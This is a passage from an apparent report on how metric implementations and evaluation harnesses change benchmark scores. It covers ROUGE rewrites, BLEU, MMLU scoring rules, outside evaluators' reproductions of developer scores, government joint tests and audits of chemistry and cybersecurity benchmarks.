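The faulty wrappers mostly altered the text before the Perl program received it. AJ/pyrouge split it into single characters, so the program compared letters instead of words. For the two sentences about lamps, which have 22 and 27 letters with 19 matches, this would raise ROUGE-1 from 50% to 78%. Grusky used this package to give Lead-3 a ROUGE-1 score of 73.89. Its correct score was 40.34, and the best model in the comparison had 47.78. Earlier versions of several packages swapped the summary and the reference, which exchanges precision and recall but leaves F1 for ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 unchanged. A user who looked only at F1 would not have noticed.

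Many of the rewrites got stemming wrong. According to the py-rouge developer's notes, reproduced in openEuler's *python-py-rouge*, the stemmer in NLTK, a standard Python language library, differs slightly from the one in ROUGE-1.5.5. A rewrite that uses NLTK's stemmer therefore stems some words differently.

ROUGE-L caused more trouble because Lin's paper defines two versions of it. The sentence-level version treats each text as one series of words. The summary-level version compares the texts sentence by sentence and combines the matches. Suppose the reference is "Lamps sold well. Profits rose." and the model writes "Profits rose. Lamps sold well." The longest series of words in the same order in both texts is "Lamps sold well", which is three of the five words, so the sentence-level score is 60%. The summary-level score is 100%, because each sentence of the reference has a complete match.

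*ROUGE score*, the documentation for Google's package, defines "rougeL" as the sentence-level version and "rougeLsum" as the summary-level one. When Grusky tested rougeLsum without stemming, all its scores matched the original. Choosing between rougeL and rougeLsum makes a large difference in practice. In the forum thread *Facebook/bart-large-cnn has a low rouge score on cnn_dailymail*, a user scored the same summaries both ways and got 29.8 and 39.6.

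Other mistakes were in the arithmetic. A package from Microsoft, which 221 papers named, calculates F1.2 where it should calculate F1. The general formula is

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall),

and a β above 1 gives recall more weight. For the lamp sentences, F1.2 is 51.5%, compared with 50% for F1. From the package's version history, Grusky concludes that a developer confused two settings of the Perl program. One of them has the value 1.2 but belongs to a different metric, ROUGE-W.

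Implementations can also mishandle repeated words. PaddleNLP, a language toolkit that was not among the 17, stores the words in a set, which keeps only one copy of each. In 2021, a user asked on the GitHub *Issues* page for the package called rouge what "1 2 1 2" should score against the reference "1 2 3 4 5 1 2 6". If repeats count, all four words match and ROUGE-1 is 66.7%. With sets, the first text has two distinct words and the reference has six, two of them match, and the score is 50%.

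Some packages calculated correctly but had different default settings. Sumeval removes stopwords (common words such as "the") by default. Other packages shorten long texts. The wrapper files2rouge had no stemming before October 2019, offered it as an option until July 2020 and then applied it by default, so the same command gave different scores in different years.

### Errors larger than the gaps between models

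To see how much such differences matter, Grusky scored Lead-3 with ROUGE-1.5.5 under various settings that the faulty packages or their users might have applied:

| Change from the standard settings | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stemming | +1.68 | +0.54 | +1.31 |
| Removing stopwords | −2.21 | −0.58 | −0.99 |
| Reporting F1.2 as F1 | +1.33 | +0.61 | +1.21 |
| Splitting sentences at every full stop | No effect | No effect | −3.44 |
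| Ignoring sentence boundaries | No effect | No effect | −11.17 |
| *Average gap between the five best models* | *0.50* | *0.18* | *0.53* |

All of these changes are larger than the average gap between the leading models of the time. They matter mainly because teams did not all make the same ones. Google's PEGASUS had a published ROUGE-1 score of 44.17, and Facebook's BART had 44.16. According to Grusky, the PEGASUS team appears to have used stemming, while the BART team appears not to have. If stemming had raised BART's scores as much as it raised those of Lead-3, BART would have led by 1.7 points on ROUGE-1 and would also have led on ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. This correction is rough because the effect of stemming varies between models, but it shows that the published order of the two models means very little.

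### Shared code or a shared misunderstanding

Several rows of the package table are almost identical, which could mean that programmers copied each other's code or made the same mistake. Grusky did not trace the packages' origins, and similar error rates are only weak evidence of either. Sumeval, easy-rouge and seq2seq have the same error rates without stemming, but sumeval's errors in ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 vanished when it kept stopwords. Easy-rouge never removes stopwords, so its errors have a different cause. A news summary has dozens of words, so any systematic difference, such as the treatment of commas, will change nearly every summary's score. Packages with different faults can therefore all have error rates near 100%.

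Three rewrites (Google's, SacreROUGE's and sumeval with stopwords kept) scored every summary correctly on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 but got 97% wrong on ROUGE-L. Google's package was wrong because it used the sentence-level definition, and the other two probably used it as well. Lin's paper gives two definitions of ROUGE-L under that one name, so the packages could have made the same mistake without copying. The three rewrites would probably have agreed closely with each other, and only a comparison with the original program would have revealed the problem.

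Some developers also copied from other projects. The developer of easy-rouge acknowledges taking test data from sumeval and ideas from both sumeval and a Google translation toolkit. In *ROUGE-N added*, a discussion on GitHub, a contributor offered another project some ROUGE code from a copy of seq2seq belonging to a programmer known as pltrdy. The contributor declined a request to write tests for it, partly because the code was someone else's. pltrdy also maintains the package called rouge, whose error rates nearly match those of seq2seq. The package may descend from the same code, but similar error rates don't prove this. Mistakes in benchmark code can also spread through copying.

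### Checking a rewrite against the original

In the Shuttle and seismic cases, a second program exposed errors because people compared it with the first. Researchers used the ROUGE rewrites in place of the original, usually without comparing the two. Without that comparison, a rewrite cannot expose errors in the original, and it may well add new ones.

At least two developers had tried to validate their packages against ROUGE-1.5.5, so Grusky's claim that nobody had validated any of them is too strong. The developer of py-rouge published tests that compare its output with the original's, and identified the words in one dataset that the two stemmers treated differently. Py-rouge was the only rewrite that came close to the original on all three scores with its default settings. The remaining 4% of errors may occur because it shortens long texts.

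Easy-rouge's developer also tested it against the Perl program, but through a wrapper called pythonrouge. With its default settings, pythonrouge gave incorrect ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores for all of Grusky's summaries. If the developer used those defaults, the tests compared easy-rouge with a faulty version of the original.

Wrappers need validation too, since six of the seven tested had faults. They still look like the safer choice for published scores, because they inherit the calculations of ROUGE-1.5.5, which defines the metric, and the one fully correct package was a wrapper. Validation takes little effort. A developer can run a few thousand saved summaries through the wrapper and ROUGE-1.5.5, with and without stemming, and investigate every difference. The comparison should cover the overall average as well as the individual scores, because one wrapper scored each summary correctly but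 used a faulty resampling method that added random noise to the average.

While rewriting the metric, the py-rouge developer also found a fault in the original program, ROUGE-1.5.5. When a user sets a limit in bytes, the program fails to keep a running total of the text's length and so cuts the last sentence at the wrong place. The fault has no effect at the usual limit of 665 bytes. The developer corrected it in py-rouge, which is sensible programming, but the two programs can now give different scores. If the original defines the metric, the corrected program is wrong. It would be better to report the fault to everyone who uses the metric and change the definition for all of them at once.

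### One implementation for machine translation

Researchers in machine translation had a similar problem with BLEU, a metric from 2002. BLEU looks at sequences of one to four words in a machine translation and calculates p₁ to p₄, the shares of them that also occur in a human translation. The score is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

where BP is a penalty for translations that are shorter than the reference.

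The formula doesn't define what counts as a word. A translation with "rich text" matches no words if the reference keeps "rich-text" as one word, but two if the program splits the reference at the hyphen. Research teams used to prepare the references themselves, so they made this choice differently. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) scored the output of one translation system in 12 language directions with three common ways of preparing the text. The highest and lowest scores differed by about 1.0 point on average and by up to 1.8, often more than the improvement claimed for a new method.

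The system's German-to-English score was 31.2 with a popular word-splitting tool and 33.0 with the official script of WMT, the field's annual conference. For English to Russian, the official script gave the lower score, 32.0 against 33.3, so readers could not correct for the difference by adding a constant. Post also examined seven influential papers and could not establish which method four of them had used. It could also be unclear which test set a paper had used, because the 2014 English–German set exists in two versions, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences, and many researchers did not know this.

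Post's remedy was sacreBLEU, a Python program that downloads the references itself, so users never handle them, and splits all the text into words by its own rules. It is also a rewrite, but Post designed it to produce the same values as WMT's script. With each score it prints a version string that records the word-splitting rules, treatment of capitals, languages, number of references, smoothing method, test set and program version in short codes. For example, `tok.13a` stands for WMT's standard word-splitting rules. Post took the idea of a shared program from research on parsing, the analysis of sentence structure, where researchers had compared scores for decades with a single program, evalb, and one file of settings.

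A shared program helps only if people use it and report how they ran it. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) reviewed 769 papers and found that in many of them, researchers still copied BLEU scores from earlier work without knowing how the other team had split the text. Some papers compared sacreBLEU scores with scores from other programs, and many left out the sacreBLEU version string.

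### Metric packages in use today

Reporting had not improved much by 2023. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024) covers 110 papers from that year, and about 63% of those that used BLEU or ROUGE gave no details of the implementation.

The faulty ROUGE packages also remain in wide use. Grusky tested Google's *rouge-score 0.1.2* (2022) and the other popular rewrite, pltrdy's *rouge 1.0.1* (2021), and both were still the latest versions in July 2026. The developer pltrdy does warn users that results may differ slightly from the official program's. Google's package had about 797,000 downloads a week in May 2026, according to DepScope's *rouge-score* page, and pltrdy's had about 287,000 in April, according to DepScope's *rouge* page. Many downloads come from automated systems, so the number of users is much smaller.

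Google's rewrite is becoming a second standard. Hugging Face (2020), whose libraries many AI researchers use, computes its ROUGE metric with Google's package. Lightning AI's *ROUGE Score* documentation states that its version should imitate Google's package and doesn't mention matching the Perl program. OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmeval.metrics.rouge* is a modified copy of Lightning AI's version. This makes scores easier to compare, but agreement among these packages is not evidence that they match ROUGE-1.5.5.

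The same thing has happened with METEOR, another text-overlap metric. *Meh-Tricks*, a student project by cluebbers at the University of Göttingen, scored one set of summaries with eight METEOR packages. Four of the five that wrap the original Java program gave about 0.22, and NLTK's rewrite gave 0.38. Hugging Face's package matched NLTK's score to six decimal places because it uses NLTK's code. NLTK had implemented an older version of METEOR without documenting this, and researchers who used it cited the paper on the newer version.

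Rewrites continue to appear because the standard programs don't suit every purpose. *TensorBLEU* (2025) introduces a version of BLEU that runs on graphics processors, fast enough to score a model's output during training. The paper still treats sacreBLEU as the standard for published results.

The main risk of a single shared implementation is that everyone inherits its faults. In image captioning research, for example, almost everyone uses Microsoft's package, so their ROUGE-L scores are comparable, but nearly all of them are F1.2 scores labelled as F1. Because F1.2 favours recall, it can also rank a model with longer captions above one that scores higher on F1.

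A version string lets readers work out which scores such a fault affects once someone finds it, though it does not prevent the fault. Readers mostly cannot do this for ROUGE, because 1,835 of the 2,834 papers named no package. Finding the fault still requires comparing the shared program's output with something independent of it, such as hand-calculated examples or a separate rewrite used only for testing.

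## One benchmark in several harnesses, from MMLU to outside evaluators

Most of the ROUGE packages were wrong by a clear standard, because the original program defined the correct score. But two harnesses can also give the same model very different scores on the same benchmark when neither contains a mistake. The best-known example is MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

### Three MMLU scores for one model

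In 2023 the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of language models, gave Meta's LLaMA models much lower MMLU scores than Meta had published. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes the search for the cause.

The leaderboard used a general-purpose harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab. Meta had adapted the code that MMLU's creators at Berkeley released with the test. The investigators found a third implementation of MMLU in HELM, Stanford University's collection of benchmarks, and ran eight models through all three.

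In each version, the prompt gives five solved examples before the question. The rest of the prompt differs slightly, as does the scoring rule. The table shows both for a question about how the 2008 financial crisis affected America's reputation abroad.

| | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction naming the subject | Yes | Yes, with an extra space | No |
| Label before the question | None | "Question:" | "Question:" |
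| Label before the options | None | None | "Choices:" |
| Condition for a point | The right letter is more probable than the other three letters | The model generates the right letter | The right letter plus the full text of its answer is more probable than the other three options |

Suppose the model's most probable next word is "The", at 30%, while the correct answer, A, gets 20%, B gets 10%, and C and D get 5% each. The original code marks the model correct because A is more probable than the other letters, but HELM marks it wrong because the model would have written "The".

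The EleutherAI harness multiplies the probability of each letter by the probabilities of the words that follow it. Option A is "It damaged support for the US model of political economy and capitalism", which has 12 words. Option D, "It reduced global use of the US dollar", has eight. If the model gives every word a probability of one half, A scores 0.2 × 0.5¹² = 0.00005 and D scores 0.05 × 0.5⁸ = 0.0002. D scores higher because it is shorter, so the model is marked wrong. An evaluator can offset this by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities over the length of the answer, which in this example gives A the higher score.

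All three rules are defensible. The first tests which letter the model prefers, the second also tests whether it answers in the required form, and the third tests how well it predicts the wording of the answer. The eight models scored as follows, in per cent:

| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
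| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

LLaMA-7B beat Falcon-7B by almost 10 points with the original code and trailed it by 0.8 with EleutherAI's. The order also changed at the top, where LLaMA-65B went from 7.8 points ahead of Falcon-40B to 3.9 behind. Adding a constant would not convert one kind of score into the other, because LLaMA-65B lost 15 points under the EleutherAI rule while the three weakest models gained between 7 and 10. Those three scored close to 25%, the level of guessing, whenever they had to pick a letter. They may have recognised some correct answers without being able to match them to letters.

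The comparison did not vary the prompt and the scoring rule separately. But HELM and the original code also used different prompts, and their scores differed by at most 2.4 points, so the full-answer rule probably caused most of the gap.

HELM and the EleutherAI harness were reimplementations of the original MMLU evaluation, although neither was written to check it. The comparison found no arithmetic error in any of them. The name "MMLU" specified the questions and the answer key, but not the prompt or the scoring rule.

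### Changing the harness that disagreed

Hugging Face could not say which rule was best. Choosing the one with the highest average score, on the grounds that it brings out the most ability, would have favoured the original rule. But that rule may help weak models too much by limiting them to the four answer letters. It also needs the model's probabilities, which companies selling access to closed models do not always reveal.

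Volunteers changed the EleutherAI harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning every model on the leaderboard. This made the leaderboard comparable with Meta's published scores, which was what most readers needed, but it also removed a separate measurement of the same models. Once programmers have adjusted one harness to match another, agreement between the two shows only that the adjustment worked. Keeping the old scoring rule under a different name, such as "MMLU, full answer", would have preserved both measurements.

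### What most published scores leave out

Harnesses have multiplied since then. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* counts more than two dozen, and reports that scores from evaluations with the same name can differ by up to 20 percentage points. IBM is a partner in Every Eval Ever, a project that collects results from papers, leaderboards and harness logs and converts them to a common format. By May 2026 it held more than 200,000 results.

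*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) found 31 formats for reporting evaluation results. Averaged over the formats, only 23% of results include the model's temperature, 23% the cap on reply length, and 27% the service that ran the model. Counting every result equally, the service is missing or unknown for 98%. When scores conflict, as with 63.7% and 48.8% for LLaMA-65B, the project keeps them all and records how evaluators obtained each.

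The database also shows that one formula can produce two measurements. Perplexity describes how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. It is

e^(L/N),

where L is the model's total prediction error and N is the length of the text. Some programs measure N in tokens and others in words. On the same text, and with the same L, Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. An older model, OPT-6.7B, has 10.86 and 12.29. OPT therefore looks twice as bad as Llama by one count and 1.4 times as bad by the other. The figures imply that Llama splits the text into about 1.28 tokens per word and OPT into 1.05, and smaller pieces are easier to predict.

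Batzner and colleagues also reran 14 HELM tests on three models and compared the score of each reply with HELM's official record. The rerun exposed a fault in the original run of one reasoning test, where the Pythia models' replies were empty and scored zero. The new replies contained text and scored slightly higher. The rerun of another test followed the same instructions but used entirely different examples, because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows. On a third test, about 92% of the scores matched, and the researchers attribute the mismatches to random variation in the replies.

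### Developers' scores beside Epoch AI's

An outside evaluator can also test a model and compare the result with the developer's figure. The research group Epoch AI did this for eight models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Epoch uses its own harness, so its tests are reimplementations of the developers' evaluations. But it built its GPQA code on Inspect Evals, a shared collection of benchmarks for Inspect, so its results are less independent of those from other evaluators who use the same collection.

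| Model | Developer's score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

The Mistral figure in the second column is a third party's result that the company endorsed. None of the eight gaps is statistically significant, and Epoch concludes that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically.

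The comparison is good evidence against large exaggerations but could easily miss small ones, because a gap had to reach about 4 to 6 points, depending on the model, to count as significant. As with the bookkeeping benchmark, that margin is too lenient because both scores come from the same questions.

The comparison also covers only one model per developer. An earlier Anthropic model, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a published score of 65%, but Epoch AI measured 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. The gap is significant by Epoch's test. Epoch attributes it to differences in settings but could not identify which ones, because evaluators often do not report their prompt and temperature.

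Epoch's own scoring rule can still distort results. Its grader gives no credit for a reply that lacks the required "Answer:" followed by a letter. As a result, three older models scored between 13% and 15%, well below the 25% expected from guessing.

The exact prompt now matters less for strong models on simple tests. Epoch AI found that four public versions of GPQA Diamond each used different instructions, with default temperatures from 0 to 1. When it tried various prompts and temperatures on OpenAI's gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs with one set of instructions varied about as much.

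### Scaffolds, task lists and servers

Agent benchmarks leave more room for disagreement. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent is given a description of a problem in a real Python project and must change the code to pass a set of tests. According to Epoch AI, changing only the scaffold moved the score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. In Epoch's chart, described in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, the two models' scores range from about 55% to 72% across three scaffolds.

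Those gaps can arise without a coding error, because a model with better tools is a different system. Which scaffold to use depends on the question. Epoch recommends using one standard scaffold to compare models, and leading products such as Claude Code to find out how much a model can do. A developer using a leading product and an outside evaluator using the standard scaffold can both be right and still publish scores 15 points apart.

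Evaluators also run different subsets of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI ran only 477 for its o3 and o4-mini models because of technical difficulties. Epoch AI uses 484 (*SWE-bench Verified*), and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes a set of 489 in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). A model that solves 360 of 477 tasks scores 75.5%, but its score on all 500 could be anything from 72.0% to 76.6%.

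SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its value for comparing the best models. Epoch labels it "Flawed", and OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains the company's decision to drop it. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed several models scoring between 95% and 97% in September, all with the same scaffold. The effect of scaffolds on newer benchmarks may be larger or smaller than Epoch's figures.

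The company that runs the model can affect a score as much as the scaffold does. Epoch AI tested open models on GPQA Diamond through many providers, and GLM-4.6 scored about 80% with some and below 40% with others. Some providers cut replies short or applied a lower length cap than they advertised. Others rejected requests, which Epoch counted as wrong answers for this test. MiniMax, a model developer, reports a 23-point difference on an agent benchmark between its own interface and the standard one. A second team that rewrites the evaluation code should therefore start with the same provider.

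### CAISI and the developers' figures

CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, compares its results with developers' figures mainly to check its own setup. Before evaluating GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, it reproduced the company's scores on GPQA Diamond and the AIME 2026 mathematics competition. It wanted to confirm that its servers were working properly and that a compressed version of the model performed as well as the full one.

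This check used CAISI's own set-up, so it was closer to a reimplementation than to a rerun. But it treated the developer's figure as the standard. An evaluator that gets a lower score than the developer did will first look for faults in its own set-up, and will probably stop looking once the scores match. Agreement reached this way is weak evidence that the developer's score was right.

On three other sets of mathematics problems, CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai. The prompt is only an instruction to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level, but scores were 5–10% lower without it. An outside evaluator using its own sensible prompt would have understated the model's ability, or at least measured it under less favourable conditions.

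CAISI also warns that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It lists differences in the system prompt, the scaffold and the token budget as likely causes, but does not measure the effect of each. It also describes the metric inconsistently. The GLM-5.2 assessment defines the score as the percentage of test cases passed, while the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation defines it as the percentage of tasks solved. Both give DeepSeek's model about 74%, so CAISI probably used one metric and described it loosely. Someone who rebuilt the metric from the GLM-5.2 description would get a different number, because a code change can pass nine out of ten tests without solving the task.

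CAISI's clearest reimplementation is of ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. CAISI rewrote the benchmark in Inspect and tuned the scaffold to closely resemble the official version. It published its scores without any from the original code, so readers cannot judge how well the two agree.

DeepSeek's figures put V4 Pro level with American models released about two months earlier, whereas CAISI's evaluation found it level with one released eight months earlier. The difference comes from the choice of benchmarks. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond, but the model did worse on non-public tests in CAISI's own suite, which CAISI had fixed in advance. This was a check with new test items, and it does not show that any of DeepSeek's scores was wrong.

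### Joint tests by the AI safety institutes

Governments have also compared their harnesses. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested Meta's Llama-3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports the results. The teams used different set-ups and two evaluation platforms, but they met every week and documented their settings, so the reimplementation was only partly independent.

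On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore measured 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The institutes exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to how the harnesses extracted answers and to the cap on the model's reasoning length. Singapore's score rose to 96.2% after the correction. Rerunning Singapore's code would not have revealed the problem. The published table shows a correction only for the lowest score. As in Hatton's seismic study, investigating the outlier does not remove faults that all the teams share.

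On SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, the gap was larger and nobody corrected it. The British team measured 73.3 with basic instructions. The Singaporean team added four examples and measured 77.5. The American team asked the model to reason step by step, spent time refining detailed instructions, and measured 82.7. The teams had used different settings, and the institutes proposed reporting the range of results. Before anyone investigated, the 6.5-point gap on the other test and the 9.4-point gap on this one would have looked like the same kind of problem.

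For the cybersecurity part of a later exercise, the institutes chose reruns instead. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two models on two sets of hacking tasks. They worked in Inspect and used CAISI's implementation of one benchmark. After running a common baseline, they changed one setting at a time so they could tell what caused any difference in results. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million, for example, produced almost no additional successes.

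The instructions for one shared task were to open a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was actually named "encrypt.py". This mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. The researchers found it by reading transcripts. Comparing scores from several institutes would not have revealed it.

### The same scenarios in Singapore and Korea

The most deliberate reimplementation by governments came in June 2026. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Singaporean and Korean institutes tested whether AI agents leak sensitive data during ordinary office work. The institutes designed 12 scenarios together, then built separate pipelines, partly to learn whether the implementation would affect the findings.

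Both pipelines used the same three agent models, criteria and judge model, and both ran every scenario ten times with each agent model. In Singapore's pipeline, the agent and a simulated user took turns speaking, whereas in Korea's the agent had to call the user as a tool. The pipelines also had different limits on run length, and Korea used live services for some tools that Singapore simulated. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent met every criterion for both correctness and safety.

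| Scenarios | Model | Singapore's pipeline | Korea's pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | A | 16.7 | 15.0 |
| | B | 58.3 | 35.0 |
| | C | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| Korea's six | A | 21.4 | 20.0 |
| | B | 36.4 | 31.7 |
| | C | 19.2 | 18.3 |

Five of the six pairs differ by less than 5 points. The sixth, Model B on Singapore's scenarios, differs by 23 points. If the 60 runs on each side were independent, the standard error of that gap would be about 9 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

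The other published figures show that the gap lies in correctness. Model B was fully safe in 100% of Singapore's runs and 98.3% of Korea's, but fully correct in only 58.3% and 35.0%. Counting only fully correct runs also magnified the difference. Model B met 292 of 320 correctness criteria in one pipeline and 274 in the other, a gap of under 6 percentage points, but those 18 additional misses were enough to keep 14 more runs from being fully correct.

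The models' ranking on correctness also depended on who ran the test. On Korea's scenarios, Model B met the largest share of correctness criteria in Singapore's pipeline, and Model A did in Korea's. Model C scored 89.7% in Singapore's pipeline and 74.2% in Korea's, though Singapore's figure would have been only 79.0% if it had counted eight unfinished runs as meeting no criteria. But in both pipelines, Model B had the best safety record and no model was reliably both correct and safe. Those two conclusions are stronger because they held in both implementations.

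Baek and colleagues treated the differences as part of the design and did not isolate their cause. They could have done so by changing one component at a time, for example by running Singapore's simulated user in Korea's pipeline. Without such a test, a coding error in either pipeline remains possible.

Both pipelines used the same judge, so its errors could affect both sets of results. Human reviewers agreed with the judge on 99.3% of the criteria they checked in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. In one disagreement, an agent had to summarise a list of software issues without revealing sensitive data, but it read only the titles. The judge counted this as safe because the agent had never seen the data. The human reviewer marked the criterion as not applicable because the run had not tested whether the agent could leave the data out. If the judge made the same mistake in both pipelines,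 their safety scores could agree and both be too high.

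## Rebuilt pipelines for chemistry and cybersecurity benchmarks

Singapore and Korea planned their two pipelines together. Two other groups reconstructed evaluations after publication in 2026, one in chemistry and one in cybersecurity. In the chemistry case, several systems with different designs scored highly because of the same faulty component.

### One encoder in several chemistry papers

MassSpecGym is a benchmark that tests how well AI models identify molecules from mass spectra. A mass spectrometer breaks a molecule into charged fragments and records their masses, and the model uses this spectrum to choose the molecule from a list or generate its structure. Liu, Bushuiev and colleagues (2026), in *MassSpecGym in the Wild*, audited 26 papers that reported scores on the benchmark in its first year. They reported problems in at least 17 of the papers in June, and in at least 18 in an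 October revision. The problems included test data leaking into training, shortcuts that bypassed the spectrum, and coding errors.

Many of the generating systems have two parts. An encoder turns the spectrum into a fingerprint, a long list of yes-or-no features of the molecule's structure, and a decoder turns the fingerprint into a molecule. Researchers often write a new decoder but reuse an existing encoder called MIST.

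MIST's developers had tested it on one spectrum at a time. To process several in a batch, a program pads the shorter ones with empty entries, which the encoder should ignore. The code should have added minus infinity to the padding's score, which would have reduced its weight to zero. It added 1 instead, so the padding counted about 2.7 times as much as it would have with no correction. The encoder's output for a spectrum could depend on which other spectra were in the batch.

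DiffMS, a generating system, used the same code and came with its own trained copy of MIST. Several later systems adopted that copy, and one paired it with a decoder called MolForge. That system's first guess was right for 31.75% of the test spectra when it processed 24 at a time, but for 10.73% when it processed them one at a time. With a clean encoder, the figure was 3.29%. That last test included 474 spectra that the earlier tests had left out, but they can explain only about 0.3 percentage points of the fall.

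The padding error does not fully explain the high score. Liu and colleagues found that the copied encoder behaved as if it had seen test data, but they could not reproduce this behavior by following the documented training recipe. They found the problem by training a new encoder from the description, since rerunning the system with its usual batch size would only have confirmed the 31.75%.

Two systems with separately written decoders could both have scored well because of this encoder. Copying had spread the error, as with the faulty ROUGE packages, and the error tended to raise the systems' scores together. The score of FRIGID, another generating system, fell from 18.29% to 9.05% in the revised audit, but the corrections did not substantially change the systems' ranking.

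Rewriting all the code would not have revealed a fault in the benchmark's data. In the task of picking the correct molecule from a list, the correct molecule and the decoys came from different sources and were often written in different notation. A classifier given no spectra picked the correct molecule 99.66% of the time. Its score fell to 8.2% after the auditors put every molecule into the same notation. To detect such shortcuts, they recommend replacing every spectrum with a constant and checking that the score drops sharply.

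### Different settings, same predictions

The audit also scored one set of predictions with several versions of each metric. The June version did this for DiffMS and the October version for FRIGID:

| Metric and setting | FRIGID | DiffMS |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matches, ignoring 3D arrangement (standard) | 9.05% | 2.46% |
| Exact matches, including 3D arrangement | 4.97% | 2.46% |
| Similarity, radius 2, 2,048 bits (standard) | 0.387 | 0.286 |
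| Similarity, radius 2, 1,024 bits | 0.397 | 0.297 |
| Similarity, radius 3, 4,096 bits | 0.319 | 0.214 |
| Distance, threshold 15 (standard) | 12.60 | 16.02 |
| Distance, threshold 100 | 37.99 | 21.21 |

Similarity is the number of features two fingerprints have in common, divided by the number that appear in either. In a shorter fingerprint, more features share a position, which creates false matches and raises the score. The radius controls how many neighbouring atoms each feature describes, so a larger radius makes matches less likely.

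Distance is the number of bonds that two molecules do not share, so lower is better. If they have 20 and 22 bonds and their largest common part has 18, the distance is 20 + 22 − 2 × 18 = 6. The exact calculation is slow, so the program attempts it only below a threshold and otherwise uses a quick lower bound. Switching off the stricter bound barely changes FRIGID's distance, from 12.60 to 12.56, but also raising the threshold to 100 triples the distance.

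In June the auditors wrote that such differences were enough to reorder a leaderboard without any change in the predictions. Their numbers support this for leaderboards that mix settings, which can easily happen when researchers copy scores from each other's papers. Under the standard settings, FRIGID scores 12.60 and DiffMS scores 16.02, where lower is better. But if someone scored FRIGID with a threshold of 100 and copied DiffMS's standard score, FRIGID would rank below DiffMS, with 37.99 against 16.02.

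There is less evidence that the ranking changes when every model gets the same new settings. FRIGID leads on every version of similarity and exact matching. DiffMS would lead on distance if both models used a threshold of 100, but the two columns come from different versions of the audit, which may have treated missing predictions differently.

### What eight cybersecurity benchmarks left out

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audits eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions. For each benchmark, it distinguishes the evaluation described in the documentation, the evaluation the released code runs, and the decisions the auditors had to make where neither source specified what to do. It compares nine settings, including the prompt, the limit on reply length, and the handling of unreadable answers.

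In an audit of nine settings for each of eight benchmarks, missing information was much more common than disagreement. Documentation and code agreed in 28 of the 72 cases, the documentation left the setting undefined in 36, and the audit classed the other eight as contradictions. Only three of those eight are plain conflicts between documentation and code. Another three are conflicts between two example scripts for the same benchmark, RedSage-Bench. In one of the last two cases, the paper gives a temperature but there is no released code for running the model. In the other, the code uses a constant that is missing from the paper.

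A single conflict between a paper and its code can still change a score substantially. The paper for CyberMetric, one of the eight benchmarks, specifies random sampling at a temperature of 1.0, but the code sets no temperature and in effect always picks the most probable token. A model called Primus-Merged scored 17.2% with the code's setting and 57.2% with the paper's. Switching settings changed whether 274 of its 500 answers were marked correct, mostly because it altered the format of the replies.

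### Original and standardised scores

Berriche and colleagues then wrote a harness that applies consistent settings to all eight benchmarks but keeps their questions and answer keys. GPT-5.4 extracts and grades the answers, and unreadable answers count as wrong. The ten models' average score rose on every benchmark, by 1.3 to 32.9 points. The table gives the models' percentage scores on two of the benchmarks. The last four models listed are specialised for cybersecurity.

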